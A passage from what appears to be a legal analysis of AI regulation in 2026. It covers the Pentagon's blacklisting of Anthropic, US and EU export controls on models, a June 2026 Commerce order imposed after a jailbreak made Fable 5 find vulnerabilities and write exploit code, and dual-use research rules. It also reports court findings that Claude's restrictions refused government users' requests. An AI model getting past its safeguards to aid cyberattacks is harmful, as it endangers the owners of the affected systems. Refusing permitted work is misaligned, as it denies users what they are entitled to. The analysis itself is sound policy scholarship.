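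On 25 September the Washington court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority considered it reasonable to exclude a company whose restrictions might cause military operations to fail. The majority rejected the retaliation claim because the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential. The two rulings concern different laws, so the Washington ruling did not overturn Judge Lin's.

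The judges also emphasised different facts about how far Anthropic could control Claude. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Washington majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Lin found that in one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model.

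Both findings can be true, since a company may train a model to refuse some tasks and still be unable to detect a breach of contract. If it cannot detect breaches, the contractual restriction depends largely on the customer's good faith. A technical restriction is harder to ignore, but the Washington majority treated it as part of the risk that justified excluding the company.

The ruling in Anthropic's favour does not force the Pentagon to accept the restrictions. Judge Lin noted that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, and that the dispute was over the wider penalties. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. A vendor can therefore keep its own model out of a use, but it cannot prevent that use if a competitor will supply a similar model.

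On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to a rehearing. The government's appeal against Judge Lin's March order was still open in October.

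The same contractual problem would arise in the EU. If a vendor sold a system to a member state's army exclusively for defence, Article 2(3) would exempt the sale and the use, so even the bans in Article 5 would not apply. International humanitarian law and national law would still bind the army, but neither was written for AI. The vendor could add its own restrictions to the contract, but the army could then buy from another vendor.

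## How export controls turn on the end use and the end user

Selling an AI product to an army can take it outside the AI Act's scope, but the same sale may need a government licence under export law. In the United States, the main rules for commercial items with possible military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. They cover items in the United States, American items anywhere in the world and some foreign items made with American technology.

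In the regulations, the Commerce Control List describes items by their technical characteristics, and an exporter checks the item and its destination to see whether it needs a licence. Part 744 covers end uses and end users, and many of its rules also apply to items that are not on the list. By mid-2026 the bureau did not enforce the list's only entry for AI model weights, so whether exporting a model required a licence depended almost entirely on Part 744.

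### The main rules in Part 744

| Section | Items covered | End use or end user | Destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 744.2 to 744.4 | Any item subject to the EAR | Nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons | Most or all countries, depending on the weapon |
| 744.21 | For China and some other countries, only items on a special list | Military | Burma, Cambodia, China and others |
| 744.22 | Any item subject to the EAR | Military intelligence | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and others |
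| 744.23 | Depends on the end use | Building supercomputers or making advanced chips | Mainly China and other countries under a US arms embargo |
| 744.6 | None needed | Support by a US person for weapons or military intelligence | Depends on the end use |

The rules on weapons of mass destruction are the broadest. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 744* prohibits unlicensed exports of any item subject to the EAR for the weapons activities it defines. A spreadsheet program could need a licence if the exporter knew it was for a missile project.

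Whether a firm needs a licence to export AI to China can depend on whether the end use is military or military-intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* limits the military rule for China to a special list of items, which has no entry for model weights. The military-intelligence rule, the Bureau's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, has no such limit. An American firm could apparently supply the hiring tool in the invented case to a Chinese infantry division without a licence, unless another component, such as encryption, put the product on the special list. The firm would need a licence to supply the tool to a Chinese signals-intelligence unit, even if both units used it only to rank recruits.

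The rule on US persons restricts what American citizens, residents and companies may do for certain foreign projects, including working on them as employees or contractors, whether or not an item is involved. In January 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) extended the rule beyond weapons of mass destruction to some support for military intelligence. Part 744 also contains the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American items, often including items not on the control list.

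### What an exporter has to know

Most of these rules apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the end use or end user at the time of the export. Section 772.1 of the EAR defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer it if a person consciously disregards or wilfully avoids the facts. A company cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff never to ask what customers do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) calls this practice "self-blinding" and prohibits it.

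Under the bureau's "Know Your Customer" guidance, an exporter can generally rely on what a customer tells it unless there is a red flag, meaning a sign that the item may be going to an improper use or destination. If there is a red flag, the exporter must make inquiries. If it can't resolve the concern, it should abandon the deal or consult the bureau.

The knowledge test differs from the AI Act's intended-purpose test, which depends mainly on the provider's own documents. A clause banning military use would not help a vendor that knew an intelligence service was using its product.

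The test works better for a firm that sells a few machine tools a year than for one with millions of users. A common red flag is a product that does not fit the buyer's business, such as an order for sophisticated computers from a small bakery. A general-purpose model fits almost any business, so this red flag will seldom appear. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that regulating use pushes AI providers to monitor customers and judge their intentions, although the providers' commercial interests may conflict with public ones.

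### Letters to a single company

The government can also require a licence without showing that the exporter knew of a prohibited end use. In an "is informed" letter, the bureau tells a company that particular transactions now need a licence because of the risk of such a use. The notice may be oral at first. Under the rule on exports of certain cameras, for example, a written notice must follow within two working days, according to the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations.

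Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The government does not publish them, but public restrictions often follow.

A letter from the Commerce Department changes a company's duties even if the product, its use and its user all stay the same. It binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor may still be free to ship a similar product to the same customer. Commerce can send a letter quickly, which is useful when officials learn of a specific danger. But letters are secret, and this is a serious drawback because other companies cannot learn from them which sales the government considers risky. In June 2026 Commerce used a letter to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, a far broader restriction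 than the usual letter about particular customers.

### Re-exports, transfers and deemed exports

American export controls continue to apply after an item leaves the United States. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export, which may need a licence even if no American is involved. Changing its end use or end user within one foreign country is a "transfer (in-country)". A foreign university may therefore need a licence to move an American model from its linguistics department to a missile project.

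Under section 734.13, releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, called a deemed export, to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. It generally needs a licence only if sending the technology or code to that country would. The rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs.

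Much depends on what counts as a release. The 2026 Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under a 2016 bureau rule, a brief look at an item or potential access to technology was not necessarily a release. The person has to learn something about the technology. Giving an engineer a copy of a model's weights probably meets this test, but letting a visitor type questions into a chat window probably does not.

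### Published weights and remote access

Section 734.7 excludes published software and technology, meaning anything the public can obtain without restrictions on passing it on. The rules in Part 744 on "any item subject to the EAR" therefore do not cover published weights. In the invented case, a Chinese military-intelligence unit can download the original model without anyone breaking these rules. An American engineer who helped the unit fine-tune it would still need a licence, because the rule on US persons applies even when no item subject to the EAR is involved.

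The hiring firm's fine-tuned version is still subject to the regulations because the firm has not published it, even though nearly all of its training is in a file that anyone can download. The firm sells it to employers under a commercial licence, which normally forbids them to pass it on. If the firm posted its version for everyone, that version would leave the regulations too. Export law can thus restrict a private sale to one foreign customer more than a release to all of them. The usual defence is that nobody can contain a file once it is published. That explains why controls stop at publication, but it does not show that publication is safe.

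A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau concluded that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic departed from this position. On 30 June 2026 Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would expressly authorise the bureau to regulate remote access. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that the bureau lacks this power, although legislators sometimes write bills to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

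Even on the older view, some controls apply to remote access. An American provider that knowingly ran a model for a Chinese military-intelligence body would be performing a service for that body, so the provider could need a licence under the rule on US persons even without an export.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration tried to add AI models to the control list a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporting them to any country would have required a licence. Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 listed partners, such as Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could have used an exception if they stored the weights securely. The bureau would normally have refused applications for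 other destinations.

The rule controlled weights because a thief can copy them instantly and then more easily remove a model's safeguards. It placed no new restrictions on using a model through a chat application or a developer interface. It exempted published weights because the bureau judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. The bureau knew of no open-weight model that had reached 10^26 operations.

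It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. The bureau reasoned that nobody would have a reason to steal a model weaker than a free one. That reasoning holds for general ability but not for specialist skills. A closed model with mediocre general scores but excellent skills in weapons design would have been exempt from the list, leaving only the end-use rules to stop its export.

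The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, objecting in a press release quoted in the Harvard Law Review essay that it "stifled American innovation". Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told the bureau not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The essay describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown and Reddie, in June 2026, describe it as unenforced. Either way, the controls on weights never took practical effect.

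### Further training under the American and European thresholds

The 2025 rule also had to settle when an open-weight model that somebody trains further, and then keeps private, stops benefiting from the original's publication. It exempted the new weights unless the additional training exceeded the higher of two amounts:

- 2.5 × 10^25 operations (the rule's explanatory text gives 2 × 10^25, but the list entry itself gives the larger figure);
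- 25% of the compute needed to match the most advanced published model.

The percentage therefore refers to the best published model of the day, whichever model the firm modified, while the EU's one-third threshold refers to the compute of the original model. A firm below 2.5 × 10^25 operations could rely on the American exemption without knowing how much compute the original developer had used, which avoids a serious difficulty with the European test.

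The new weights also had to meet the entry's basic condition of 10^26 operations, counting both the original training and any later training. The table assumes that matching the best published model takes no more than 10^26 operations, a realistic assumption in January 2025.

| Compute of the original open-weight model | Further training that would make the modifier a provider in the EU | Further training that would have put private weights on the US list |
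|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | More than 3.3 × 10^22 | About 10^26 |
| 3 × 10^25 | More than 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
| 9 × 10^25 | More than 3 × 10^25 | More than 2.5 × 10^25 |

The hiring firm's 5 × 10^22 FLOP is 1/500 of the American limit of 2.5 × 10^25. Thomson Reuters' specialist training of Qwen3.5-397B used 1/54 of that limit, although it may exceed the EU threshold. The higher American limit is defensible, since the EU threshold mostly determines who writes documentation, while the American one would have determined whether a file could leave the country. A small amount of training that makes a model dangerous would fall below both thresholds.

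The American rule was stricter about synthetic data than the EU's guidelines. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to count the compute that generated the data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the compute that trained it. Suppose a firm used 10^24 operations to train a small model entirely on unpublished answers from a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26. The small model would have counted as exceeding 10^26 operations and needed a licence, unless published models were already strong enough to exempt it. The EU's guidelines count the compute for generating the answers in some cases, but not the compute that trained the model that produced them.

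This is a sensible idea, because a model can acquire abilities from a stronger one at far less cost than developing them independently. But it would be hard to apply, because a firm that bought answers from a closed model would seldom know how much compute was used to train that model.

### The May 2025 guidance on training models

On the day it announced the withdrawal, the bureau turned to the end-use rules. Its Bureau of Industry and Security policy statement warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence and weapons uses in China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. It listed three activities that may need a licence:

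- exporting such chips to a company, such as a foreign cloud provider, that will use them to train models for a customer with headquarters in one of those places;
- changing the use or user of chips already abroad for the same purpose;
- support by a US person for such training.

The introduction to the guidance's list ties the licence requirement to knowledge that the model will serve a military-intelligence or weapons use, but the individual entries mention only knowledge that the training is for a Chinese customer. It is better to read the guidance as requiring both kinds of knowledge, because Part 744 does not prohibit training models for Chinese companies in general. A careful cloud provider may still treat any large training run for a Chinese customer as a reason to ask questions. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* points out that the guidance can give exporters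 the "knowledge" that triggers a licence requirement, since they can no longer plead ignorance of the risk.

Under companion advice on due diligence, which the law firm Wiley summarises in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, exporters should look more closely at data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. A building's power supply is a practical warning sign because a seller can check it more easily than a customer's intentions.

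The guidance is less useful for a firm that modifies an existing model. It defines training as feeding a model "large quantities of data", which may not include fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. It also concerns chips and services rather than the finished model. If an American contractor adapted an open-weight model to analyse intercepted messages for a Chinese intelligence service, the general rule on US persons would apply however little compute the work used, because the contractor would know whom it was helping.

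Breaking the rules can lead to civil or criminal penalties. The bureau also warned that it may put foreign companies on the Entity List for supporting such training, even if they have broken no rules. This gives a foreign cloud provider a reason to check its customers more closely than the regulations require.

### The EU's catch-all control

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) also combines a control list with rules on end use. Its list, Annex I, has no entry for general-purpose models as such, so the important provision for them is the catch-all control in Article 4. An exporter of an unlisted dual-use item needs a licence if a national authority has informed it that the item is or may be intended for a prohibited use. An exporter that is aware of such a use must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. If the exporter only has grounds to suspect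 such a use, its duty depends on national law.

Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and missiles that can carry them, are on the list of prohibited uses, much as in the United States. The rule on military use is considerably narrower. It applies only if the buyer's country or the destination is under an arms embargo, and it covers these uses:

- building the item into listed military goods;
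- using production, test or analytical equipment to develop, make or maintain such goods;
- using unfinished products in a factory that makes them.

If an embargoed army used a general-purpose model to read intercepted messages, that use would probably fall outside all three of the regulation's categories of military end use, unless the model was built into a listed military system. Using the model to help design a missile guidance unit is more likely to be covered, because a model might count as analytical equipment. It is also unclear whether China counts as embargoed, because the regulation recognises embargoes in certain formal decisions, while the EU's 1989 embargo on China rests on a political declaration by heads of government.

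Article 5 partly fills the gap for surveillance. Even without an arms embargo, it covers unlisted items that are "specially designed" for covert surveillance through information and telecommunications systems, when their end use may involve internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An ordinary chat assistant is not specially designed for surveillance, but a version fine-tuned to identify dissidents in intercepted messages might well be. Fine-tuning could therefore bring a model within Article 5 even if it used very little compute.

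The EU also treats making software or technology available electronically to someone outside its territory as an export. This clearly covers downloads and may cover some remote access, although a customer who only sends prompts doesn't obtain the software. Published material may fall under the exemptions for information in the public domain, but these are in the notes on the control list, so it is less certain that they protect an exporter who knows of a prohibited use under Article 4.

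The nearest European equivalent of a deemed export is technical assistance to a foreign resident who is temporarily in the EU. Article 8 controls such assistance only when it relates to items on Annex I, so at EU level it would not cover help with an unlisted model. The EU also has no general rule like the American one on transfers within a foreign country.

### The research institute abroad

Suppose the hiring firm is American, the research institute is in China, and the firm wants to send the institute a copy of its fine-tuned model. The model is not on the control list, and the 2025 rule would not have put it there, since its total training compute is well below 10^26 operations. The firm has not published its version, so Part 744 applies.

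The firm should first check whether the institute is on the Entity List or another restricted list. It should then ask what the institute will do with the model, who will have access to it and whether the institute will pass on copies. The regulations do not require a written answer for every sale, but a signed statement would help the firm show later what it knew. If the institute credibly says it wants to study bias in automated hiring, and nothing suggests otherwise, the firm can export without a licence.

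Several facts should make the firm look further:

- The institute will not say which department wants the model.
- Its published papers have co-authors from an intelligence service or a weapons laboratory.
- It asks the firm to remove safeguards that have nothing to do with hiring.
- It wants delivery through an unrelated company in another country.
- It asks for further training on intercepted messages or weapons data.

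None of these proves a prohibited use. A paper with a military co-author might be about battlefield medicine, for example, and the firm could resolve the concern by asking about the project. The request for training on intercepted messages is much more serious because it points to a likely use. Unless the firm gets a convincing explanation, it should not proceed without a licence.

The institute's work for the Chinese army would not automatically mean that the firm needs an export licence, because the military rule for China covers only items on the special list. The firm would need one if the institute served military intelligence or a weapons programme, or were on the Entity List. The firm may struggle to tell these situations apart, since a customer that works for an intelligence service is unlikely to disclose this.

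If the institute's researchers visit the firm's office in the United States and only type questions into the model, the firm has probably not released any technology to them. If the firm lets them copy the weights, it should treat this as an export to China. An "is informed" letter could change either conclusion.

Suppose the institute receives the model for research and, a year later, gives it to a military-intelligence unit. The firm's export was lawful if the firm had no knowledge of this use at the time. The handover is a transfer under American law, and the institute needs a licence for it. The institute also needs a licence if it keeps the model but starts using it to analyse intercepted messages for the unit.

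The firm cannot recall the file, but once it knows that a violation has occurred, it may not go ahead with a transaction. Sending the institute an update would be a new export, made with knowledge the firm lacked a year earlier, and answering technical questions could count as support by a US person. The firm should stop both and seek advice from the bureau. If it had kept the model on its own servers, it could also have cut off the institute's access, but it would have had more information about the institute's use and so a weaker claim to ignorance.

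A firm in Germany that sent the same model to the same institute would have to notify the German authority if it was aware of a use that Article 4 covers. Article 4 would probably not cover a project to read intercepted messages, though Article 5 might apply if the firm had specially designed its version for covert surveillance. After delivery, the EU regulation would not require the institute to seek permission for a new use. The firm would have to assess the use again only when it exported something more, such as an updated version of the model.

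## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

Part 744 ordinarily requires an exporter to consider a particular customer, as the hiring firm does with the research institute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a military intelligence rule in that part to require a licence for every foreign user of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

### From release to restoration

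Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and received approval to deploy it.

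Officials then learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the government tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed.

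An "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic just after 5 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of either model, including access by any foreign national anywhere. The restriction applied to anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including Anthropic employees without either status. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Fortune (2026), and the requirement had no end date.

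The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

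The product with weaker safeguards thus came back first. This makes sense if Commerce was choosing trustworthy users, since it could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company reports that it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

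Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- Officials will get early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic will promptly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint security research.
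- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard.

The German broadcaster DW reported that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls also referred to an agreement to detect and address security risks proactively. The commitments contain no deadlines or penalties. Anthropic describes them as a mix of existing cooperation and new proposals, so it is hard to tell how much the order itself achieved.

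### How serious the bypass was

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both his account and Anthropic's very different one.

Anthropic says Amazon's technique exposed only routine defensive work. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. If so, the technique would have given a Chinese intelligence service nothing it could not already get from a Chinese model.

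These results do not show what a better jailbreak might have exposed. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The government could reasonably worry that one weakness in the safeguards meant there were others. Anthropic replies that testers had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The government has not published its own evaluation, so outsiders can examine only the company's evidence.

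### A rule about certain countries, applied to every foreigner

One of the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user or use in listed countries such as China and Russia. The letter covered every country and, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

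The best argument for such a broad order is the risk of diversion. An intelligence service would be unlikely to open an account in its own name, but it could use a front company in a friendly country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for the concern, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement that applies regardless of country or end use. The risk of diversion also doesn't explain where Commerce drew the line. A Canadian engineer at an American software firm counted as a foreign person, but a front company incorporated in Delaware did not.

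The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The provision fits the order better than the military-intelligence rule does because it could justify controls on a technology rather than on particular customers, but it raises a procedural question.

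Representative Sam Liccardo and three colleagues from both parties raised that question in an 18 June letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires before identifying an emerging technology. They also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. They wanted answers by 26 June. Commerce does not appear to have published a reply.

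Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, confirmed at a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said it did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but that an "is informed" letter does not require their formal approval.

That explanation may be enough for section 744.22, which exists partly so that Commerce can act quickly, but it does not cover the separate process for emerging technologies that the members of Congress cited. If Commerce needed both provisions to justify a worldwide order, explaining the procedure for only one of them does not answer the question.

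Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, Kessler also denied that the order resulted from a phone call. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model, and that such assessments were the job of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic, however, reports that the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The centre could hold that view and still consider the remaining risk too high, but only a published assessment would show whether it did.

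### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Foreign users of Fable 5 only exchange text with Anthropic's servers. Commerce therefore had to treat that exchange as an export, or as a "release" of technology when the user was in the United States. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible and distinguishes three things it might have been trying to control.

| What Commerce controls | Who needs a licence | Main difficulty |
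|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic's foreign employees who handle them | Leaves out ordinary users, and may exclude researchers needed to fix the safeguards |
| Dangerous outputs | Foreign users who receive information needed for a controlled item, such as a cyberattack tool | Commerce must say which outputs and which items |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | Commerce had long treated remote use as outside export law |

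Weights fit the regulations most easily, but a control on them would not have ended public access to Fable 5. Outputs could qualify as "technology" because the law's definition includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items. The order did not rely on this definition. It named the two models and did not identify any controlled item they might help someone make.

Commerce's remaining theory, based on access, had the least support in its own earlier practice. The department's three advisory opinions on cloud software weigh against that theory, as does the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* also identifies a practical mismatch between export rules, which developed around separate transfers of an identifiable item, and hosted models, which are continuously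 available to anyone with an account.

The government's best reply is that unrestricted access eventually amounts to handing over the technology, because it allows distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying Claude's abilities this way.

The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is persuasive for someone who asks Fable 5 to debug a web page, but less so for a rival laboratory that sends millions of systematic queries. Commerce could have restricted such querying, however, without restricting every user.

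The government had other legal options, each with drawbacks. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could add a temporary entry to the control list, in a category reserved for newly identified items, but it would first have to settle on technical parameters. All developers could then see which models the control covered. Treasury sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the statute behind them bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

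Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the export-control statute, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether remote access is an export, and Commerce can again rely on the theory that it is.

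### A capability control in the form of an end-use rule

"Is informed" letters about chips have usually concerned specific buyers, according to Just Security. A chip maker that receives one can comply by refusing to sell to those buyers. Published accounts of the Anthropic letter describe a general fear that foreign military intelligence would use the models, but mention no finding about any customer. Anthropic could not have complied by screening customers better, because even a perfectly vetted foreign customer needed a licence.

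The way the dispute ended also suggests that the controls were triggered by what the model could do. Commerce lifted them after Anthropic changed its classifier and promised more testing, with no reported change in who its customers were. The end-use rule let Commerce act quickly, but the concern was the model's capability once somebody got past its safeguards.

If Commerce imposed the controls because of what the models could do, it should have imposed them on every model with the same capabilities. Rozenshtein reported in June that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. The 2025 control-list rule, whatever its faults, had a published compute threshold that any developer could check. After the Anthropic letter, a competitor could not tell which ability, at what level, would lead to the same controls.

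The order put the whole duty on Anthropic, which had to separate foreign users from Americans, apply for licences and risk prosecution for mistakes. This is reasonable for the safeguards, because only Anthropic could repair them. It is a poor way to check nationality, because a business customer such as Legion knows who its employees are and Anthropic does not. Commerce could have let American companies certify their own staff. The annex of 26 June was a small step in that direction, because it cleared the listed organisations and their foreign employees.

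Customers had no duties under the order but suffered much of the harm it caused. A company that builds on a hosted model can lose its product overnight because of a fault it did not cause in a model it cannot inspect. If the invented hiring firm had rented access to Fable 5 instead of fine-tuning published weights, employers would have lost their ranking tool on 12 June, although ranking job applicants has nothing to do with military intelligence.

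### The voluntary testing framework

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. Developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with trusted partners, and public release normally comes later. The government uses classified benchmarks to decide which models qualify, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

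The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the Anthropic order made the framework voluntary "in name only". On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited release, similarly described the arrangement as involuntary pre-approval.

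Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for this argument because it shows an official linking the threat of export controls to participation in a voluntary programme. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's dissemination if they do not follow the order's procedure.

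There are two legal reasons to be cautious about calling it a licensing system. The disclaimer in the executive order limits only what that order authorises, so it did not prevent Commerce from using separate powers under export law. Those powers cover only foreign access, so a developer that could verify its users' nationality could ignore the programme, receive an export letter and still serve Americans without a licence.

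That second point is of little help to a company with hundreds of millions of unverified users. Refusing the government's request could mean losing every customer for weeks, and a lawsuit would probably take longer than a negotiated settlement. In practice, the two measures work much like licensing for such companies, but without the published criteria or right of appeal that a licensing statute would normally provide. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) attributes the use of such blunt tools to the lack of a standard process for evaluating security risks and of proportionate remedies. Anthropic takes a similar position, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent procedure.

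## When AI output falls under dual-use research rules

The hiring firm in the invented case also offers its model to a virology laboratory, where the model might propose changes to a virus. US rules on dual-use research could then apply. These rules are conditions on federal research money and depend on what an experiment could produce. Unlike export controls, they do not attach to the model or its sale. The duties fall on the project's lead scientist (the principal investigator), the institution that employs them and the funding agency.

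### From a list of agents to a list of outcomes

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces the rules to papers published in 2012 that described making a highly virulent pathogen spread more easily. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) required funding agencies to review a project if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus, and could be expected to produce one of seven effects, such as greater transmissibility. A 2014 policy gave research institutions their own review duties, and 2017 guidance dealt with potential pandemic pathogens.

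The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged earlier policies and widened their scope. In silico research, which is done wholly by computation, remained outside that scope, and the policy offered only voluntary guidance on it.

The 2024 policy never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy and called for a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible. The National Institutes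 of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research, stopped accepting applications for such work, according to its *Implementation Update*.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Its seven outcomes are almost the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy, but the new policy drops the list of agents. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a shift in focus to the potential consequences of research. The change matters for AI because a model can propose a virus that nobody has made yet and that is therefore on no list.

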